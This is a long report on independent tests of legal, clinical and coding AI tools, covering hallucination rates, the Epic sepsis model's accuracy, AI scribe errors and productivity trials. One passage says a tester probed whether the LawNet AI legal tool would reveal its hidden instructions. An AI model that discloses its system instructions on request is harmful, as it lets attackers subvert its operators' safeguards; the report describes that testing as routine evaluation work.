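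Some of the authors had helped build STARA, the tool that did best, with a score of 83%. When they checked its apparent mistakes by hand, they found that 135 were correct answers the government lawyers had missed, and they raised its score to 92%. They did not check the commercial tools' apparent mistakes in the same way, partly because Westlaw's tool had 596 apparent false positives.

Correcting the answer key would probably not have helped the commercial tools much. On three questions that the researchers checked for every tool, STARA found seven state laws missing from the survey. Westlaw's tool found five, presumably from the same seven, and Lexis+ AI found three. A corrected key would have given Westlaw's tool five more right answers and two more wrong ones, and Lexis+ AI three more right and four more wrong. Still, the fair comparison for both tools is with STARA's uncorrected 83%.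 Westlaw's tool also accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions. This is a limitation of the product, but it means the tools did not get identical prompts.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. None was a commercial product, and the researchers, at the University of Luxembourg, were independent of vendors. The 317 questions covered European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. Most of the faulty answers had only one such claim.

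The lowest hallucination rate, 8%, came from a system using GPT-5 on civil law. When an outside legal expert wrote new questions, the same system's rate on civil law rose to 34%. That increase is a good reason to be wary of a hallucination rate from a single test, although the researchers conclude that their findings generalise, and the weakest model did stay near the bottom.

The exact rates also need caution. A stricter measure, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts, sometimes gives a higher rate than the broad measure. That would be impossible if the broad measure included every contradicted claim, so the two must use different evidence.

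### LawNet AI and the Singapore benchmark

The Singapore Academy of Law built LawNet AI to answer questions on LawNet, its legal research platform. Lee (2025) reported in *AI-powered search engine to help Singapore lawyers with legal research* that LawNet had about 10,000 subscribers, more than three-quarters of the country's private lawyers. Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, examined the tool in a testing programme led by a government agency and the AI Verify Foundation.

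Resaro, an outside company, tested LawNet AI, and its *Grounding Legal Research* describes the test as independent. Resaro checked whether the answers were correct and complete, whether the tool would reveal its hidden instructions, and whether it gave the same answer when a question was misspelled or reworded. One lesson was that generic test questions miss failures a legal expert would catch, such as reliance on a superseded decision. But Resaro's summary omits who paid for the test and gives no scores, so subscribers can't tell from it how well the tool did.

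The available scores for LawNet AI come from a much weaker source. Someone using the name JonathanSu published a Singapore legal AI benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. An anonymous user of an Indian legal forum listed some of the results in *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 39.2%, the legal assistant Lucio got 27.5%, and Harvey got 7.8%, about the same as LawNet AI. The post doesn't explain who wrote the questions, how the answers were graded, who paid for the benchmark, or whether the vendors agreed to take part.

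The three percentages fit a test of 51 questions marked right or wrong, with 20, 14 and four correct answers. If that guess is right, the 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17% to 41% for Lucio and 3% to 18% for Harvey. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Harvey would then be too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Lucio could be chance. Harvey may have had little Singapore law to search, though that would not explain LawNet AI's score. The forum tells readers not to take its posts as factual, and buyers should give these numbers very little weight until someone can check the questions and the grading.

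### Current Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis products

Vals AI's scores for CoCounsel come from version 2.0, released in August 2024, and cover four tasks that don't include legal research. The 2026 Stanford scores cover only the fifty-state survey tools. None of these tests measures how often the companies' current research assistants give a wrong answer to an ordinary legal question. Both sets of scores predate the language model that Thomson Reuters launched in 2026.

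Court records show that errors still occur. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer's CoCounsel briefs contained false quotations. Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*, quotes the court's account of how it became suspicious. The principal brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and the judges then found three problematic citations. The case shows that bad citations can reach a court even when a lawyer uses a legal publisher's tool. It can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have written with CoCounsel without such mistakes.

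Judges are also more likely to notice some errors than others. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if they have 30 days to appeal. A tool could say yes and cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the person might give up an appeal that was still open. The citation would pass a check that covered only whether the rule existed and dealt with appeals.

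*From Process to Evidence* examined the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts. Under a model rule that judges may adopt, users should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". The documents repeatedly call for evidence that doesn't exist, such as error rates, and the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Legal aid programmes have been told to track their own error rates. Existing studies count the errors particular tools made at one point in time, but don't measure how serious the errors are or how often a lawyer would catch them.

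Some customers test AI products without publishing all their results. The Australian law firm Allens (2025) runs a public benchmark of general language models on Australian law. It also tests several legal products, but it left Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI out of the 2025 edition. It said that single questions might not show such products at their best and that it wanted to avoid broad comparisons between different kinds of tool. That is a reasonable concern, but other firms deciding whether to buy these products can't see what Allens found.

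## Independent tests of clinical tools

Only lawyers can check legal answers, and they may disagree. Some clinical tools are easier to test because they predict which patients will fall ill, and hospital records later show who did. Several teams have used such records to test the Epic Sepsis Model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the patient record software that about half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that looks for early signs of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

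Epic's information sheet gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. An external validation is a test on data from a place or time other than those the developers used. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, so its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Its positive predictive value, the share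 of those stays that involved sepsis, was only 12%.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Those orders go into the record that the model reads, so if a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the score jumps at 12:15, the score can count as a correct prediction of a case the doctor is already treating. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of that team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two teams had defined sepsis differently. But the Michigan definition is much closer to what a hospital needs, since an alert is of little use once treatment has started.

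A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients showed that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which scores were counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

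According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied to the 2021 study that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to cast a wide net, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed. The threshold argument is weak because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and although a higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed even more. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of them.

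Epic had a better case on tuning, because the model's performance did vary between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the AUCs from earlier external validations between 0.47 and 0.83, so the model came close to Epic's figures at some hospitals and did no better than chance at one or more others. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

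### A retest that confirmed Epic's figure

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals retrain it on their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, which a spokesperson called the current international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Epic told outside researchers that the new version of its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. The researchers, who included Wong and Singh from the 2021 study that had strongly criticised the first version, then ran their own test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 visits to four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The lowest is just under Epic's range and two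 are above it, which is strong support for Epic's claim. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

Two details make the result less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These were 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have led some of them to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore have made a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, although sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived.

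Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by running the new version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing anyone the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition used for reporting hospital quality, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The choice of definition alone changed the AUC by as much as 0.09.

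The choice of patients mattered more. In 68% of these visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Most of them were never likely to have sepsis, and a model can easily score them below someone seriously ill. Among the 43,247 patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. A doctor on a ward should expect an AUC closer to 0.75 than to 0.89.

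### Why most of the alerts are still false

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients at the rates the researchers found. For the new version, they set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Per 1,000 patients | First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | Second version, Michigan, 2024–25 | Second version, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
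| Have sepsis, alert | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Have sepsis, no alert | 44 | 16 | 7 |
| No sepsis, alert | 159 | 163 | 43 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 775 | 796 | 939 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 12% | 13% | 20% |

At MetroHealth the model had an excellent AUC and gave a false alarm for only about 4% of the patients without sepsis. But just 18 of every 1,000 patients there had sepsis. Among those 1,000, the model caught 11 cases and gave about 40 false alarms, so about four in five alerts were wrong.

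In general, the share of alerts that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of patients who have the illness, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of patients without it who set off a false alarm. If the MetroHealth model kept the same *s* and *f* in a hospital where 6.6% of patients had sepsis, as in the 2021 study, about half of its alerts would be correct. For an illness that affected one patient in 1,000, barely 1% would be. In practice, *s* and *f* also vary between hospitals, so a vendor's positive predictive value is of little use to a buyer whose patients are different.

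The two Michigan columns aren't strictly comparable, because the later study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who went home. When both versions were tested on the same patients, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's.

The table also counts each patient once, whereas the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts for one person. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score as an alert, staff at Michigan would have had to deal with 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. A hospital also can't copy its threshold from another, because catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia.

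One correct alert in eight may be acceptable if a nurse responds with a quick look, but less so if the response is a course of antibiotics. The researchers didn't measure whether the new version saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, and 95 had moved to the new one.

### Published evidence on radiology products

Few vendors' products have had as much outside testing as Epic's. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products for reading medical scans, all with the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in Europe, and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for products on the market in March 2023, in an update with the same main title.

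| | First survey (2020) | Update (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed study | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a study of effects on decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers | 237 | 421 new ones |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 116 (49%) | 188 (45%) |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |
| Papers that collected data prospectively | 19% | 16% |

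A paper counted as independent if the vendor had neither funded it nor supplied an author. The share of independent papers fell from 49% to 45%, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that it has grown.

The share of products with evidence nearly doubled, partly because the products had been on sale for longer. Most of those in the first survey had come out in the previous two or three years. Of the 85 products that appeared in both surveys, 39% had a study in 2020 and 81% in 2023. Vendors seem to get studies published eventually, but a hospital that wants a new product will often have to choose before any exist.

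Even 66% is generous, because one paper is enough for a product to count, whoever wrote it and however well the product did. The survey percentages don't show how many products have at least one independent study. European law requires vendors to provide clinical evidence before they get the CE mark, but the public can't see that evidence. Large studies of AI in breast cancer screening have appeared since the second search, though Antonissen and colleagues say such evidence is still rare in other areas.

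### Answer engines for doctors

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with citations to medical literature. American doctors send it more than a million questions a day. The company's best-known accuracy figure comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) cites the company's announcement that OpenEvidence was the first AI to score above 90% on the exam. Exam questions have known answers and include all the facts needed to find them, but a doctor's question about a real patient may lack both.

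*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with three general models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. A group of 149 doctors compared pairs of answers on five qualities, including accuracy and sources, without knowing which system had written which. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15% and rated the rest about equal. They also preferred OpenEvidence to the other two models, and on all five qualities.

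OpenEvidence helped to plan the study, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers had ties to the company, and they fixed their analysis plan in advance and released the data. But the company emailed 12,000 doctors and only 1.2% completed the survey. Half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured the tool more strongly than the other half did. The graders also often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy and three other qualities, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. The Stanford graders of legal answers reached 0.77 on a somewhat different version of the measure. The median rating took about two minutes, hardly enough time to look up the sources in two long answers.

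Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* the same month, in which general models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. They say that study's questions came from an organisation's ChatGPT service and its 12 graders all worked at one institution. In each study, the type of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better. Doctors may well ask the two types of tool different things, and each may be better at what its own users ask. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, OpenEvidence still won, but its lead on accuracy (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) shrank from 25 points to 14.

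These preferences don't give an error rate, because a doctor who prefers one answer may be choosing between two correct answers or two bad ones. *Promise or Precaution* comes a little closer to an error count. Eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. Roughly one in eight had larger faults, and "almost entirely" could cover a wrong dose. There were only 80 ratings, and the study's authors made them.

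### Note-writing assistants

Researchers have counted errors more precisely for AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and reviewed 356 of the drafts. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

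| Type of error | Notes affected | Scored 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Here a hallucination means something that nobody said in the consultation. This is narrower than the Stanford definition, which would also cover many of the accidental inclusions, such as a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. In one of the more serious errors, a draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

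Nineteen drafts (5.3%; 95% Wilson interval about 3% to 8%) had an error scored 4 or 5. If the reviewed drafts were typical, around 400 of the 7,545 would have had a serious error before the doctors edited them. The true number may be higher, because the doctors judged drafts of their own consultations from memory, usually a few hours later, and wouldn't have noticed if a draft left out something they had also forgotten.

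The scribe's vendor supplied a different figure, the percentage of each draft that doctors kept. They typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes unchanged. The 91% they kept is not a measure of accuracy. A doctor may change one word to correct a dangerous dose, or rewrite a page because they dislike the style. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, although they had found no errors in any of the 26 drafts they reviewed.

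The closest vendor figure for comparison is Pieces Technologies' claim of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000, which the Texas attorney general challenged. At Davis, 2.5% of drafts had a hallucination scored 4 or 5, or about 2,500 per 100,000 drafts. The two rates can't be compared directly, because Pieces' product summarises hospital records and the company may define "severe" differently, but those differences would have to be large to explain the gap.

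Other studies have found similar kinds of error without giving a rate per note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six products tested left something out. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations. That figure includes anyone who had ever noticed one, so it could be high even if very few notes were affected.

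The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the results for the 20 approved vendors. Each had received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its product wrote. Medical professionals found that:

- 12 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
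- 9 made things up, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned any.
- 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures are shares of products, and two notes per product are too few to show how often any one product makes errors. The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the products are changing quickly.

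Ontario's buyers had evidence of these errors when they approved the products. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 20 of the 530 scoring points, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval.

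## Controlled experiments on productivity

Ontario's tests showed what the scribes got wrong, but not whether they saved doctors time. Randomised trials are the best way to measure time savings. Several of the best-known trials involve programmers, partly because software companies already log every change to their code.

### A timed test of GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub Copilot is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant in the British evaluations. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues describe a trial they ran in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. One of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, two at GitHub and one at MIT.

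"The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity: Evidence from GitHub Copilot" reports an experiment that gave 45 of 95 freelance programmers, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Both groups had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see. Anyone who finished within half an hour earned $160, and the pay fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than two and a half hours. The programmers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes and those without it 161, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%.

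The 95% interval for that 55.8% saving runs from 21% to 89%, partly because only 35 people in each group finished the task. The dropouts also weaken the comparison, since random assignment determined who started in each group but not who finished. Fifteen people without Copilot and ten with it didn't finish. If the dropouts were mostly slow programmers, the 55.8% probably understates the benefit.

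The paper calls the Copilot group "55.8% faster", a common phrasing that can confuse readers because it means the group took 55.8% less time. Someone who needs 55.8% less time gets 126% more done per hour (1/(1 − 0.558) = 2.26). Other trials report gains in output per hour, which makes the same improvement look much bigger.

The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task. But a small web server is a common programming exercise, and Copilot's training data probably included many examples. The task also required no knowledge of an existing project, and the researchers did not examine the quality of the code. Google's trial with 96 of its own engineers, also on a single set task, found a saving of only about 21%, again with a wide interval, as Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*

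### Trials at three companies

Employers care more about results from months of ordinary work than from a timed exercise. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen programmers or teams before the others. Demirer stressed to MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the trials themselves. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft.

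The main measure was the number of pull requests each programmer completed per week. A pull request is a batch of finished code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the project. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Company | Programmers | Effect of using Copilot on weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
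| Accenture | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero by itself. The intervals are wide partly because output varies so much and partly because many people who were offered Copilot didn't use it. Programmers at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks. Only 8.5% of those offered Copilot there signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5%, but by then the programmers without Copilot were asking for it too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

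The researchers kept the benefit of randomisation by comparing everyone the companies had offered Copilot with everyone they hadn't, then scaling up the difference to allow for those who never used it. Suppose the group with the offer completes 10% more pull requests, and 40% of that group use Copilot while nobody else does. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the average effect on users is 25%. The 26% in the table is also an effect on users. A manager who buys a licence for every programmer gets only the smaller gain, like the 10% in this example, until more of them use it.

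Cui and colleagues also give estimates that compare users with non-users over time, rather than relying only on random assignment. At Accenture, this method gives an increase of 53%, compared with 18% from the randomised method. At the manufacturer, it gives 2%, compared with 54%. The estimates are noisy, so some of the difference could be luck, but it shows that a company's figures can depend heavily on who is in the comparison group.

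Accenture had started another trial but abandoned it after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Nobody had recorded who was using Copilot, so the researchers had to estimate it. They estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with an interval wide enough to include a large rise. Including that trial would reduce the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The researchers put it in an appendix and explained why, which is reasonable. But they registered the trials only after the fact, so readers can't check whether they had planned to leave out trials like this one.

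Pull requests are an imperfect measure of work because a programmer can complete more of them by splitting the same work into smaller batches, and an assistant that makes code easy to produce may encourage this. Cui and colleagues argue that company conventions keep the typical size of a pull request stable. They also looked for signs of worse code. After programmers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, while at Accenture the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%. Newer and more junior programmers at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from it.

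### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial designed to avoid the problem with counting pull requests. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

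Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, using AI could not inflate their measured output by changing how they divided up the work.

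When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available. The programmers recorded their screens and noted how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. Together they finished 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

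The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI were by chance slightly harder, so the researchers corrected for this using the programmers' own predictions.

The programmers predicted before the study that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%. The outside experts METR consulted were further off, with 34 economists predicting savings of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

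The programmers also reported the trial's times themselves, and they could judge time fairly well in general. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is what people have to estimate in a survey on time saved. If METR had only sent them a questionnaire at the end, it would have reported a 20% saving.

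People sometimes underestimate the benefit. In GitHub's experiment, the programmers guessed that Copilot had improved their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35% on average. METR's programmers hardly changed their estimate after months of working with and without AI. In both cases, people may have been reporting what they expected of the tool more than what they had noticed while using it. A buyer therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard percentage, because the METR programmers' estimate was 39 points too high and the GitHub programmers' was about 21 points too low.

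### Why they were slower

The researchers labelled what the programmers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings, which covered 84 hours. With AI allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI-written code.

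Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, and so perhaps used it when they shouldn't have. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. The researchers also found evidence against some simpler explanations. For example, programmers broke the no-AI rule in only three of 54 recordings, and those who used similar editing software whether or not AI was allowed were also slower with AI.

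The programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to the predicted task time. A company that measured productivity by counting lines would have recorded a large gain.

The trial is strong evidence that experienced people can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down. It is much weaker evidence about what AI does for other programmers. Sixteen people is a small group, and many software jobs don't involve a huge, mature project that the programmer has known for years. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. They also warned that better models might soon speed up even these programmers, so the 19% slowdown may not apply to current tools.

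### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

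The main difficulty was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do so for half of their tasks. In surveys, 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that might take 20 hours by hand. Some also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

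Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 54 minutes and the other two to 12 minutes, a total saving of 24%. If the programmer keeps those two out of the study, the measured saving will be only 10%, even though the measurements for the included tasks are correct.

Agents also made time harder to measure. By late 2025, many programmers would start an agent and then turn to something else. If a programmer runs two agents during the same hour and records an hour for each task, the trial counts two hours of work instead of one.

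These problems probably make the estimates too low. METR thinks AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put more people off taking part. So the change among returning programmers, from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved, although the direction is plausible.

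METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence, including a survey of 349 technical workers, among them programmers, researchers and academics, from February to April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

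AI can increase the speed of work more than its value, because it changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend five hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 85 hours by hand, and the other 35 hours on ordinary work at the usual speed. That week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher worked three times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and done five more hours of ordinary work. The week was more valuable only if the dashboard is worth more than that extra work.

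METR doubts even the lower answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Two of the respondents who claimed the largest gains had published work METR could look at, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. Still, trials and surveys are hard to compare, because most of the trials tested tools from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are more recent.

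Anthropic, which makes Claude, has reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, used this figure rather than an experiment to estimate that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output (Kwa, 2026), but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. This assumption most needs evidence, because in METR's first trial AI increased the amount of code without saving any time.

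### Law students with and without AI

Vals AI did not test lawyers using the tools, but two trials tested law students using them. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders marked the work without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 made students much faster on every kind of task, but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly.

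In the second trial, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: vLex's Vincent AI, which uses retrieval-augmented generation, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a general model that reasons step by step before it answers. According to the trial's registry entry, Barry (2024), *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, students would do six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, with random assignment to Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI.

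Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality and speed of the students' work. Best of AI, a news aggregator, reports that 127 students took part and that o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28%. On five of the six tasks, Vincent AI raised productivity by 38% to 115%, and o1-preview by 34% to 140%. These are gains in work done per hour rather than time saved, since no tool can save more than 100% of the time. If quality had stayed the same, they would mean 28% to 53% less time with Vincent AI and 25% to 58% less with o1-preview. Some of the gain may reflect better work, in which case the time savings were smaller.

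The tools differed more in the errors students made with them. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work contained some hallucinations. Those who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. This supports the case for connecting a model to a legal database, although students also got the law wrong without AI.

vLex's press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), said that Vincent AI had produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans, which is a more flattering account of what the researchers called roughly the same amount. The company described the trial as the third independent test in a row in which Vincent AI had excelled. Later that year vLex withdrew from Vals AI's study of legal research before its publication, so a customer who read only the company's announcements would get a selective picture of the tests.

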